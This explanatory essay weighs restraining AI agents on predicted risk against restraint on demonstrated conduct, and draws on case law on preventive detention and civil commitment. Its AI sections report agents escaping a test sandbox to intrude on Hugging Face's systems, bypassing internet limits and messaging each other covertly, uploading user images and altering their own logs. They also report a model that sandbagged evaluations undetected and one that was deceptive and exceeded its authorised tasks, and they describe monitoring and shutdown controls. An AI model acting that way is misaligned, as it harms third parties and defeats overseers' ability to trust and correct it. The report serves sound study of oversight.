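# Restricting deployed AI systems: predicted risk versus demonstrated harmful conduct

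## What it means to restrain an AI system, and on what grounds

Restraining an AI system means limiting what it may do or stopping it from running. The question of whether to do this comes up mostly with AI agents, which don't only answer questions but also use tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to take actions over many steps. The people in charge of an agent can restrain it because of something it did, or earlier, because some measurable feature suggests that it may do harm. Courts have long faced the same choice about people. Waiting for harm can mean acting too late, but acting on warning signs stops many systems that would have harmed nobody.

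OpenAI restricted its own models three times in August and September 2026. In August it began monitoring all tool use by Astra, a model then in development, because early evidence suggested that Astra might be capable of serious cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In late September it called off the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and had gone beyond its authorised tasks, according to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). At about the same time it paused training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI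 models* (2026). The August decision was based on a measured ability, and the September decisions were based on behaviour in staged tests and an actual breach.

### Risk proxies, test behaviour and conduct

A risk proxy is a measurable feature that is harmless in itself but is used as a sign of future harm. Examples can include the length of an agent's run and its measured ability. Developers often base rules on ability by setting a capability threshold, a level at which the developer or the law requires stronger safeguards. Astra reached the "Critical" threshold, which OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines as abilities that could open unprecedented routes to severe harm. That finding did not depend on whether Astra had harmed anyone.

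A propensity test is a staged test of what a system tends to do, rather than what it can do. A more capable system can be less prone to misbehave. When OpenAI released Astra in September, its *Safety overview* (2026) placed the model at the Critical level for cyber capability. Yet in a simulation built on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator who ranked the two models by ability would therefore restrict Astra first, while one who ranked them by tendency would start with Sol.

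Demonstrated harmful conduct is an action the system provably took that caused harm or crossed a stated boundary. Some of these actions clearly harm someone. For example, OpenAI found at least 53 instances in which an agent had uploaded a ChatGPT user's image to an outside hosting site, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI pauses AI model training second time in 3 months*. Others cross a boundary but do little or no harm. One agent took public information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet, which exceeded its instructions but exposed nothing secret, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

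A boundary can serve this purpose only if someone has stated it. Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity academic at Monash University, told The Indian Express that organisations often deploy agents without specifying what they may and may not do. Their monitors then check the agents against "a vague, unwritten sense of 'good behaviour'". If nobody has written the limit down, the dispute over whether an agent crossed it starts only after the event.

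Conduct can also occur inside a test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This counts as conduct because the intrusion was real. GPT-6.1 Astra's lapses, by contrast, are test behaviour because OpenAI found them in the staged tasks it used to decide on a release.

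Precursor conduct is a minor or failed violation that does no harm itself but is of a kind that can lead to harm. Weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, agents in training left one another messages in a shared software store and reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. Arora's example of a warning sign is an agent that is refused access and tries another way in, as one did on an Australian Medicare website. Precursor conduct serves partly as a proxy, since it matters because of what may follow, but the agent has at least begun to break a rule.

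Anyone who restrains systems on a forecast has to account for the base rate, the share of all cases in which the harm occurs. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent run in 10,000 ends in harm, and that a monitor catches 99% of the harmful runs but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million runs, the monitor would catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones. It would also flag 9,999 runs that would have done no harm, which are called false positives, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. If the harm were rarer and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, an even smaller share of flags would be correct.

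Findings about conduct can also be mistaken, though the investigator is checking a past event rather than estimating a future one. The check depends on accurate records, which an AI system may try to alter. The Indian Express reported that roughly one in five of the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion had tried to tamper with their own activity logs.

A deployed system is one in real use by the public, customers or the developer's own staff. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research, where developers train and test models in closed environments, from internal deployment to employees and external deployment to everyone else. By that division, the agent that reached the chatbot in September was not yet deployed. The same grounds for restraint apply at each stage, but the people who lose something differ.

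### From extra logging to withdrawal

A restraint is any limit on a system's operation. The lightest is extra logging, in which the developer or operator keeps fuller records of what the agent does without interrupting its work. These records allow trajectory monitoring, or judging an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of each action alone. This can reveal a pattern, such as fifty requests for files the task does not need, even if any one request might look innocent. OpenAI says its own monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

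Requiring approval for certain actions slows the agent at chosen points. For example, an operator might let an agent draft payments but require an employee to release them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has described an automated version in which one AI system reviews each action another proposes. If the reviewing system flags an action as potentially harmful, the run pauses until a person has checked the action.

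Reducing permissions removes a tool, a credential or a network connection and leaves the rest in place. OpenAI resumed training after its September pause with internet access cut off, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Permissions can also differ from one customer to another. When Astra launched, OpenAI limited access to the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

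An interim pause is a short stop while people check whether a suspected problem is real. OpenAI expects staff who receive its most serious alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A suspension follows a conclusion that there is a problem, and lasts until whoever imposed it is satisfied that the problem is under control. The September halt was a suspension. OpenAI said that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", the Los Angeles Times reported.

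Withdrawal permanently removes a system from use. OpenAI did the equivalent with GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had the model. For the research model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI quarantined the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and are needed to run it.

This order is only approximate. An hour's pause may disrupt an office very little, while permanently losing web access can make a research agent useless. Each step also requires someone to have built the means to take it. Under a bill in the US Congress, AI companies would need a working way to slow, pause or switch off their models, according to a report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website.

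### Where a restraint falls, and who pays for it

The same measure can affect one job or millions of users. At its narrowest, it applies to a running instance, which is one copy of the model working on one task. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that gives each of OpenAI's research jobs an identification number and can cut off the model's output for that job within 35 seconds of a stop order. OpenAI has separate systems that take down whole deployments. A restraint on a model version is far wider because it covers every copy that runs on the same weights.

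The operator's deployment lies between these. The developer makes the model, and the operator runs it in a product or workplace. OpenAI is both when it runs ChatGPT, but a bank that builds an assistant on OpenAI's model is only an operator. A developer can cut off a single operator whose controls are careless, and an operator can switch off its own agent while the model keeps running elsewhere. The operator's role can also be split between companies. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* distinguishes inference providers, which host and run models, from deployers, which serve models or applications to end users.

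A restraint can also apply to a user's account. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make it refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. Everyone uses the same model, and the extra refusals are based on suspicion of the user.

How widely a restraint should apply depends on how well one instance's conduct predicts that of the others. Unlike human offenders, copies of a model share their weights, which is a reason to expect them all to behave similarly. Yet in the Hugging Face intrusion, some agents found the other agents' message board, wrote in their reasoning that the activity was unethical, and took no part. Behaviour also depended on the setting. In an evaluation built afterwards, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and control software of the public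 ChatGPT product. A breach in a research environment is therefore weaker evidence against a bank's assistant running the same model than the shared weights alone would suggest.

Stopping a single instance is sometimes not enough. About 700 agents ended up working together in the July breach, and according to Arora, none of them looked suspicious individually. Monitoring each agent separately would have revealed no obvious instance to stop.

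Much of the burden of a restraint falls on people who did nothing wrong. Suspending a model version takes the service from every customer, including those whose agents never left their assigned tasks. Delaying a release has a similar but milder effect. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* predicted that businesses and consumers would wait longer for new agents. OpenAI shares the burden, and has acknowledged great cost and delays to its own research.

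An unrestrained agent burdens different people. Website owners had to clean up spam posted by OpenAI's agents, and the company told more than 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity on their systems. Many of those organisations probably had no dealings with OpenAI and no chance to refuse the risk.

### The case for each ground

The best argument for acting on proxies is that, for some harms, the first demonstrated case would already be the disaster that a restriction was meant to prevent. OpenAI prepares for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". Even when damage is reversible, people may have little time to intervene. In July the agents went from finding exposed login credentials to administrator-level control of several Hugging Face computing clusters in about two days.

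A proxy also lets a developer decide how to respond before it is under commercial pressure. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends that developers set risk thresholds in advance and be prepared to pause if the corresponding safeguards are not in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development as a common feature of developers' policies.

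Restrictions based on conduct are better targeted than restrictions based on predicted risk. They leave capable systems alone unless those systems misbehave, and they give the developer a specific fault to repair. They are also easier to contest, since a customer told that a model is too capable can only dispute a forecast. If the reason given is that an agent used somebody else's password, the customer can ask for the log.

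Test behaviour is an attractive middle course because it shows what a system does before outsiders depend on it or are harmed by it. But the system may behave differently in real use. The hundredfold difference between OpenAI's set-ups shows how strongly results can depend on test conditions. Tests can also miss things. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model was able to underperform on purpose in evaluations without being detected.

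Many decisions mix these grounds. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused training for two weeks in the summer in response to the Hugging Face intrusion, a ground based on conduct. A week earlier, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had described OpenAI's slowing of work on Astra as perhaps the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns, a ground based on a proxy. OpenAI gave both reasons in its own account.

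The September pause mixed grounds in another way. After one agent reached the internet, OpenAI paused its most capable models as a group. It had grounds in conduct for restraining the model behind that agent, but it included the other models because they were similarly capable. Their capability served as a proxy for risk, even if the agent's conduct prompted the decision.

Developers also disagree about when a pause is necessary. In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By September 2, Fortune (2026) had reported a training pause at Anthropic as well.

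The ground for a restraint also affects when it can end. If the ground is a breach, the developer can fix the fault that caused it and test the fix. If the ground is capability, the developer cannot easily make the model less capable without damaging the product, so the restraint will usually last until the safeguards around the model satisfy whoever imposed it. OpenAI's decision to resume training without internet access addressed both concerns, because it closed the route the agent had used and limited what any equally capable model could reach.

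## How criminal and civil law tie restraint to conduct

Criminal law normally allows the state to punish people only for what they have done. The state can also confine people without convicting them, to prevent future harm, but courts treat this power as an exception and attach conditions to it. Similarly, in civil law a person can usually claim money only for harm that has already happened, and needs an injunction to prevent future harm.

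### What the state must prove in order to punish

A conviction for a serious crime normally requires a voluntary act. A man who hits somebody during an epileptic seizure has not acted voluntarily. Failing to act can also count if the law imposes a duty, as when a parent does not feed a child. The accused must also have had a guilty mind, which usually means that they intended the harm, knew that it would follow or consciously ignored the risk of it. Some lesser offences, such as speeding, do not require a guilty mind.

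The act must have been a crime when it was committed, so that people can know in advance what to avoid. The prosecution has to prove the charge beyond reasonable doubt. The penalty should be proportionate to the offence, although American courts enforce this weakly. In *Ewing v. California* (2003), the US Supreme Court upheld a sentence of 25 years to life for a repeat offender who had stolen three golf clubs. Under the leading opinion, a state may hold repeat offenders for longer to stop them offending again. A forecast of further crime can therefore lengthen a sentence, but only for someone already convicted of an offence.

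In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the U.S. Supreme Court made the need for an act partly a constitutional rule. California had made it a crime, punishable by at least 90 days in jail, to "be addicted to the use of narcotics". One police officer had seen needle marks on Robinson's arms, and another testified that Robinson was not under the influence of drugs when he saw him the next morning. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict Robinson either for using narcotics or for being an addict. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It regarded addiction as an illness, which can begin with prescribed medicine or even before birth, and held that imprisoning someone for it violated the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The Court said that even one day in prison would be too much for the "crime" of having a common cold.

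The ruling barred California from jailing people for being addicts, but it did not limit other kinds of restraint. The Court said states could still punish people for buying, selling or possessing narcotics, and could force addicts into treatment, with periods of confinement if necessary. According to Eckhardt, in *Control and Treatment of Narcotic Addicts*, courts relied on the remark about treatment when they first upheld the compulsory commitment of addicts.

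Six years later, in *Powell v. Texas* (1968), a man convicted of being drunk in public argued that he was an alcoholic and could not help it. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for four justices, replied that Texas had punished an act society had an interest in preventing, even if Powell's condition had in some sense caused it. Justice Byron White cast the fifth vote against Powell but suggested the answer might be different for an alcoholic with no home to drink in.

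The U.S. Supreme Court adopted Marshall's view in *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson* (2024). Grants Pass, an Oregon city of roughly 38,000 people, about 600 of them homeless, had banned camping on public property. Offenders faced fines, then a temporary ban from the parks, and up to 30 days in jail if they defied the ban. The Court upheld these laws because they applied to anyone who camped, including a backpacker on holiday or a student protester. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution protects people who have no other shelter and face fines for using public land, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court upholds ordinances regulating public homeless encampments*. Justice Clarence Thomas said that *Robinson* was wrong. The majority opinion also criticised that decision but did not overrule it, the ABA Journal reported.

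Under the narrow constitutional rule that survives, a legislature cannot make it a crime to be an addict, but it can punish acts that people in a given condition can hardly avoid.

### Attempt and possession

Criminal law can punish conduct that harms nobody. Someone who tries to shoot a neighbour dead and misses has committed attempted murder. For an attempt, English law requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", but it can be hard to decide when a person has gone beyond preparation. In *R v Campbell* (1991), police arrested a man who was about a yard from the door of a post office with an imitation gun and a threatening note. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted robbery because he had not yet gone in.

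Liability for attempt begins earlier under the Model Penal Code, a template many American states have drawn on. The code requires a "substantial step" that strongly supports an inference of criminal purpose, and its examples include lying in wait for a victim and scouting the place of the crime. Campbell would probably have been guilty under that test.

The law usually requires a more definite purpose for an attempt than for the completed crime, and this stricter test offsets the missing harm. In England, someone who means only to cause serious injury is guilty of murder if the victim dies, but attempted murder requires an intention to kill.

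Possession offences apply earlier still, since the owner of an illegal gun may have hurt nobody and may not plan to. Under the Model Penal Code, possession counts as an act only if the person knowingly acquired the thing, or knew they had it for long enough to get rid of it. The legislature has predicted what happens when people keep such guns, but the prosecutor must still prove what this owner did. These offences are the law's nearest equivalent to acting on precursor conduct.

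### Detention before trial

An arrested person is legally innocent, but courts have long held some defendants before trial because they might flee or threaten witnesses. The Bail Reform Act of 1984 broadened these grounds by letting US federal judges detain an arrested person if no conditions of release would reasonably protect other people.

Prosecutors used the Act against Anthony Salerno and Vincent Cafaro, whom they described as the boss and a captain of the Genovese crime family. The 29-count indictment alleged crimes including fraud, extortion and conspiracy to murder. Relying largely on wiretap recordings, the government argued that both men ran illegal businesses through violence. Cafaro replied that the recordings were only "tough talk". The trial judge ordered detention, reasoning that such businesses need constant attention and that their leaders would keep running them while on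 bail.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Bail Reform Act of 1984 by six votes to three in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). Chief Justice William Rehnquist first considered whether pretrial detention under the Act was punishment, which the state may not impose before a conviction. Unless the legislature meant to punish, a restriction counts as regulation if it serves some other purpose and is not excessive for that purpose. Rehnquist accepted public safety as such a purpose. He did not think the detention excessive, because the Act covered only serious charges, gave the defendant a prompt hearing and kept detainees apart from convicts where practicable, and because a separate statute limited how long they could wait for trial.

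The Act also requires the government to show probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds, to believe that the defendant committed the crime charged. The government must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would be enough. The defendant can have a lawyer, testify, call witnesses and cross-examine the government's. A judge who orders detention must give written reasons, and a higher court can review the order immediately.

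The decision was narrower than its result suggests. Salerno and Cafaro had challenged the Act as a whole, so they had to show that no detention under it could ever be valid. The Court declined to say when a long detention would become punishment. It also repeated an earlier statement that there is nothing "inherently unattainable" about predicting crime, but gave no figure for how often such predictions are right.

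In dissent, Marshall attacked the distinction between regulation and punishment. He supposed that Congress had found, plausibly, that unemployed people commit much violent crime and that much of it happens at night. A dusk-to-dawn curfew on the unemployed would then pass the majority's test, since its purpose would be safety. Serious criminal charges are a weak basis for treating one innocent person differently from another, because the law presumes them untrue until trial. The majority therefore could not easily distinguish the Bail Reform Act from the curfew by replying that the Act applies only to people facing such charges. Marshall also pointed out that the government had agreed to release Cafaro on bail after he became an informant, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier claim that no conditions could make his release safe.

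### How sure a court must be

Civil commitment is confinement in a hospital or similar institution on the order of a civil court, and it does not require a conviction. In 1975 Frank Addington's mother asked a Texas court to commit him indefinitely after his arrest for threatening her. Texas had already committed him temporarily seven times and indefinitely three times. He admitted he was mentally ill but denied he was probably dangerous.

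In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court described three standards of proof. In an ordinary dispute over money, the claimant only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not (a preponderance of the evidence), so the two sides share the risk of a mistake about equally. A criminal trial requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which puts nearly all of that risk on society. Clear and convincing evidence is an intermediate standard that courts use for matters such as fraud and deportation.

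A simple calculation shows why the standard of proof is higher when wrongly ruling against someone would do more harm. Suppose wrongly convicting someone is ten times as bad as wrongly acquitting someone, a ratio often associated with the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone. A jury that wants to do the least harm should then convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Courts do not express their standards as exact percentages, but the reasoning is similar.

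The Court required clear and convincing evidence for commitment. A preponderance of the evidence was too low a standard, because someone could lose their liberty over a few odd incidents. Proof beyond reasonable doubt might be impossible, because a psychiatrist has to interpret a patient's condition and predict behaviour, while a criminal jury decides whether the accused did a specific thing. The Court also expected doctors and relatives to notice a mistaken commitment and have it corrected, and it thought release could harm a seriously ill person in a way that acquittal does not harm a guilty one.

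*Clear but Unconvincing*, an article on *Addington*, argues that the Court should have required proof beyond reasonable doubt and that the lower standard harms patients' health and public safety. Kansas later chose the higher standard for committing sexual offenders and met it in its first case, so the standard can sometimes be met. That case was unusually easy, though, because the man admitted that he could not control himself.

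### Danger is not enough

Terry Foucha entered a married couple's home with a revolver, intending to steal. In 1984 a Louisiana court found him not guilty by reason of insanity and sent him to a psychiatric institution. Four years later, a panel at the institution reported that he had shown no sign of mental illness since his admission and recommended his release. One doctor testified that Foucha had probably recovered from a drug-induced psychosis, but that he had an antisocial personality, which was not a mental disease, and had been in several fights. When asked whether Foucha was dangerous, the doctor said only that he would not "feel comfortable in certifying" that Foucha was safe. Because state law required Foucha to prove that he was not dangerous, the court sent him back to the institution on the basis of this testimony.

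In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that order by five votes to four. Louisiana could not hold Foucha as a mental patient when he was no longer ill, and it could not punish him because it had never convicted him. If he had assaulted other inmates, the state could prosecute him. The Court warned that the state's argument would also let it hold any convict past the end of a sentence by pointing to a personality disorder that might lead to crime.

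Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote the majority needed, took the narrower view that a state might be able to hold someone like Foucha after recovery if it tailored the detention to a continuing and serious danger. *Insanity Acquittees with Resolved Substance-Induced Psychosis* (2023) describes a 2022 Louisiana case in which the rule still led the courts to order the release of a person whose psychosis had ended, despite clear and convincing evidence of continuing danger.

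Kansas tried to define what else a state must show. Its Sexually Violent Predator Act of 1994 applied to people charged with or convicted of a sexually violent offence who had a "mental abnormality" or personality disorder that made further offences likely. The state first used it against Leroy Hendricks, who had served nearly ten years for offences against two 13-year-old boys and was about to move to a halfway house. His record of abusing children went back to 1955. He testified that he could not control the urge under stress, and a jury unanimously found beyond reasonable doubt that he met the Act's definition.

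In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the commitment by five votes to four. The Court repeated that danger alone does not ordinarily justify indefinite confinement, but the state had also proved that Hendricks had a condition that made it hard for him to control his behaviour. The Court did not regard his commitment as a second punishment for the same crimes, because Kansas had used them as evidence of his condition, a court had to review his case each year, and he could leave once he was safe. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, objected that Kansas had said Hendricks was treatable but delayed treatment until his prison term ended. He took this as a sign that the state's real aim was more punishment.

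Five years later, the Court decided how much loss of control a state must prove. Michael Crane had exposed himself to a tanning salon attendant and, half an hour later, attacked a video-store clerk and threatened to rape her, according to Case Briefs Co's *Kansas v. Crane*. Kansas argued that it did not have to prove any loss of control, while Crane argued that it had to prove a complete loss. The Court took a position between them by seven votes to two, according to FindLaw's *The Supreme Court's Decision in Kansas v. Crane*. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kansas v. Crane* (2002) requires proof of "serious difficulty in controlling behavior", which *Construing Crane* describes as an addition to what the state's own statute requires.

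The Court wanted to separate people like Hendricks from ordinary repeat offenders, whom the threat of prison can in principle deter. Without that distinction, the state could use commitment to extend any sentence it thought too short. But the Court admitted that nobody could measure "serious difficulty" precisely, and Justice Antonin Scalia complained in dissent that trial judges would not know what to tell juries.

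### How long a restraint can last

Theon Jackson was deaf, could not speak, read or write, and had the mental level of a preschool child. In 1968 Indiana charged him with robbing two women, one of property worth four dollars and the other of five dollars. Because he could not understand the charges, the trial court committed him until he became "sane". Doctors and an interpreter gave evidence that he would probably never be able to stand trial, so the commitment could have lasted for life.

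In *Jackson v. Indiana* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state detaining a defendant only because he is unfit for trial may hold him no longer than reasonably needed to find out whether he is likely to become fit. If he is not, the state must use the ordinary commitment procedure, with its fuller protections, or release him. More generally, the Court required the "nature and duration" of a commitment to bear a reasonable relation to its purpose.

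In *McNeil v. Director* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this reasoning to a man with a five-year sentence whom Maryland had sent to an institution for evaluation. Maryland argued that observation did not require the safeguards of a final commitment decision. The Court thought this argument might have some force for a brief stay, but Maryland had been observing him for six years. A state that uses simpler procedures for observation must therefore strictly limit its length.

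European judges have considered a case in which Germany removed a limit on detention. In 1986 a German court sentenced a man known as M. to five years in prison for attempted murder and robbery, followed by preventive detention, which German courts can order for offenders they consider dangerous. At the time, the law capped a first period of preventive detention at ten years. Germany abolished the cap in 1998, even for people already in detention, and M. remained locked up after his ten years ended in 2001.

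In *M. v. Germany* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in M.'s favour on two grounds. The extra years of detention were not sufficiently connected to his original conviction, because the court that convicted him could have ordered only ten years. They were also a penalty, and Germany could not increase a penalty after the crime. German law classed the detention as preventive, but M. lived in an ordinary prison with minor privileges, such as wearing his own clothes, and received little additional help to become less dangerous. In 2011 Germany's Constitutional Court required a clear difference between preventive detention and prison. The European Court concentrated on what the detention was like in practice, while the US Supreme Court in *Hendricks* had given more weight to the legislature's stated purpose.

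### Quarantine

Of these restraints, quarantine depends least on conduct. Health officials isolate people who are infected and quarantine people who may be infected because they were exposed to a disease. Many quarantined people turn out to be healthy, and officials knowingly accept these false positives. In *Robinson*, which barred states from punishing people for being ill, the Court still accepted that a state could confine sick people to protect public health.

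Quarantine is easier to justify than detaining somebody who might commit a crime, for several reasons. Exposure is a fact about a particular person, and a doctor can often test for infection. The incubation period also limits how long the restraint needs to last. Under US federal rules, officials must reassess a quarantine order within 72 hours. A person in quarantine also doesn't carry the stigma of being thought a future criminal.

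Courts have still set limits. In 1900 a federal court struck down a plague quarantine around San Francisco's Chinatown, partly because officials enforced it only against Chinese residents. In *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights considered Swedish orders to isolate a man with HIV. The orders ran for almost seven years, and he spent about a year and a half in confinement. The Court ruled against Sweden because isolation has to be a last resort and the authorities had not shown that milder measures would fail.

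### Damages and injunctions

Most civil claims concern past harm. A negligence claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused damage. A driver who looks at a phone and runs a red light may face a fine, but owes no damages if nobody is harmed. American courts do not require proof of carelessness for some very dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, but the claimant must still have suffered harm.

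Money is a poor remedy for harm that can't be repaired. A court can instead grant an injunction, which orders someone to do something or to stop doing it. The court can fine or imprison a person who disobeys. An injunction against harm that has not yet happened is called *quia timet*, Latin for "because he fears". The person seeking it must show that a particular activity threatens them with a particular harm, but does not have to show that the defendant has a dangerous character.

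English courts have demanded strong proof of future harm. In *Fletcher v Bealey* (1885), a paper manufacturer asked the court to stop a chemical company from piling waste on a riverbank upstream. The waste would in time give off a liquid that could make the river water useless for his business. The judge required proof of imminent danger and very substantial damage. He refused the order because no liquid had yet reached the river and somebody might find a way to make the waste harmless before it did. The manufacturer could sue again if the danger came closer.

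Courts require even more before ordering a defendant to carry out work. In *Redland Bricks v Morris* (1969), a company's clay pit was causing its neighbours' land to slip, and a lower court ordered the company to restore support, which would have cost far more than the land at risk was worth. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, cancelled the order. It said a claimant seeking such an order must show a very strong probability of grave damage, and a court must weigh the cost to a defendant who has behaved reasonably. The order must also tell the defendant exactly what to do, and this one did not.

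American courts apply a comparable test to injunctions before trial. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar in training because it might injure marine mammals. The Supreme Court held that a claimant must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. The claimant must also show that they will probably win, that the balance of hardship favours them and that the order is in the public interest. The Court ruled for the Navy because it gave greater weight to realistic training.

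Civil courts usually require a claimant who wants an injunction before trial to promise to compensate the defendant if the order proves unjustified, and US federal rules generally require security in advance. By contrast, an American criminal defendant who spends months in pretrial detention and is then found not guilty generally receives no compensation.

Some civil orders can lead to punishment. From 1999, courts in England and Wales could issue antisocial behaviour orders, which banned a person from doing specified things, such as entering a particular street. The order was civil, but breaking it was a crime with a maximum sentence of five years. In *R (McCann) v Manchester Crown Court* (2002), the House of Lords agreed that the orders were civil but required magistrates to apply the criminal standard of proof to the past behaviour on which they based an order.

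### How far prevention should go

Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner, criminal law scholars at Oxford, argue for narrow limits on preventive restraint in *Preventive Justice* (2014). They accept that the state has a duty to protect people from harm. They set that duty against the state's duty to treat people as responsible moral agents and to use force only as a last resort (quoted in Beyleveld and Brownsword, *Punitive and preventive justice in an era of profiling, smart prediction*, 2019). These duties conflict because prevention may require officials to act on weak evidence or against people who have done nothing.

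Ashworth and Zedner would start by presuming that everyone is harmless. They think a person should lose that presumption only after committing a serious violent offence, and that the state should then detain them preventively only if they remain very dangerous and no milder measure would work. One reason is that someone whom a court expects to commit a crime may decide against it, and detention removes their chance to show that the forecast was wrong.

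Beyleveld and Brownsword argue that the same principles should govern punishment and prevention. They reject the objection that prevention can do without the safeguards of a criminal trial because it blames no one. Drawing on the philosopher Alan Gewirth, they reason from the premise that everyone must respect the basic conditions people need to act at all. They admit that some philosophers doubt Gewirth's argument, but their conclusion also has a practical basis, since a restraint takes away the same freedom whether it is meant to punish or to prevent.

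Beyleveld and Brownsword also discuss measures that make an act impossible instead of forbidding it, such as golf carts that stop working when someone drives them out of bounds. They would not rule these out, but would judge them by the same moral principles. Such measures can be much less severe than detention, but they leave the user no chance to choose to obey, or to break the rule for a good reason.

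Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, is more willing to accept detention based on risk. In *A Jurisprudence of Dangerousness* (2003) and later work, he argues that the state can justify detention if the risk it proves is proportionate to the restraint it seeks. A long confinement would require more probable or more serious harm than a brief one. He would also require the state to use the least drastic effective method and to review each case regularly. Outside the criminal process, he would reserve detention mainly for people whom the threat of punishment cannot deter. This criterion is close to the impaired-control test in *Crane*, but it also covers rational people who would accept punishment for a cause, such as some terrorists.

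Klein and Wittes (2011), in *Preventive Detention in American Theory and Practice*, challenge the idea that American law opposes preventive detention. They define it as any detention that does not follow from a conviction and is meant to prevent future harm. It covers prisoners of war, people awaiting deportation, witnesses who the government fears will not appear, the seriously mentally ill and people under quarantine. Many of these powers are older than the Bill of Rights and were originally broader. Klein and Wittes conclude that American legislatures and courts allow preventive detention where they think it necessary to prevent grave harm, and try to allow no more than that.

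Their evidence makes it hard to call such detention foreign to American law. It gives weaker support for detaining people because they may commit crimes, since the definition also covers drunk people whom the police hold for their own safety and witnesses not suspected of anything. Klein and Wittes acknowledge that the history does not settle whether the government should detain terrorism suspects in this way. They also find that many of these laws require something besides danger, such as a diagnosable mental illness, which is consistent with *Foucha*.

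Ashworth and Zedner accept some preventive detention, and Slobogin would allow it only under strict conditions, so their positions are closer than their starting points suggest. They disagree mainly over whether a high enough risk can justify detaining someone who has not committed a serious offence. The answer depends partly on how accurate the predictions are, but Ashworth and Zedner's objection would apply even to accurate predictions, because it concerns how the state should treat a person who can still choose not to offend.

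### The principles

Courts apply the following principles with varying strictness, and developed them for people with a right to liberty:

1. There must be conduct, or something beyond bare dangerousness. A criminal charge, a disorder that impairs control and exposure to a disease have all served as the additional fact.
2. The evidence must concern the individual. Belonging to a group that causes more harm than average, like the unemployed in Marshall's example, is not enough.
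3. The proof must become stronger as the restraint becomes more severe. A claim for money needs less proof than commitment to a hospital, and a criminal conviction needs the most.
4. The restraint should be the least restrictive that will work. A judge who can protect a witness by ordering a defendant to stay away should not jail the defendant for that purpose.
5. The restraint must have a time limit that fits its purpose. If the purpose can no longer be achieved, the restraint must end or the authorities must justify it on another ground.
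6. Someone independent must review the restraint, promptly at first and then at intervals. The authorities should have to show why it is still necessary, which Louisiana failed to do when it left Foucha to prove that he was safe.
7. Prevention must not be punishment in disguise. Calling a restraint preventive does not settle the matter if the conditions are those of a prison, or if the authorities withhold the treatment that would allow the person to leave.

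## What happened when people and animals were restrained on predicted risk

The legal principles limit when a state may act on a prediction, but it is hard to find out how often such predictions come true, because a person in custody has little chance to prove one wrong. A US Supreme Court decision in 1966 gave researchers an unusual opportunity to check.

### The Baxstrom patients

Johnnie Baxstrom's prison sentence ended in 1961, but New York kept him in a secure hospital for mentally ill prisoners. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the US Supreme Court held that the state had violated his right to equal protection by denying him the jury review it gave other people facing civil commitment. Because of the ruling, New York moved 967 other patients in his position from two secure hospitals to 18 ordinary mental hospitals, and some later went home.

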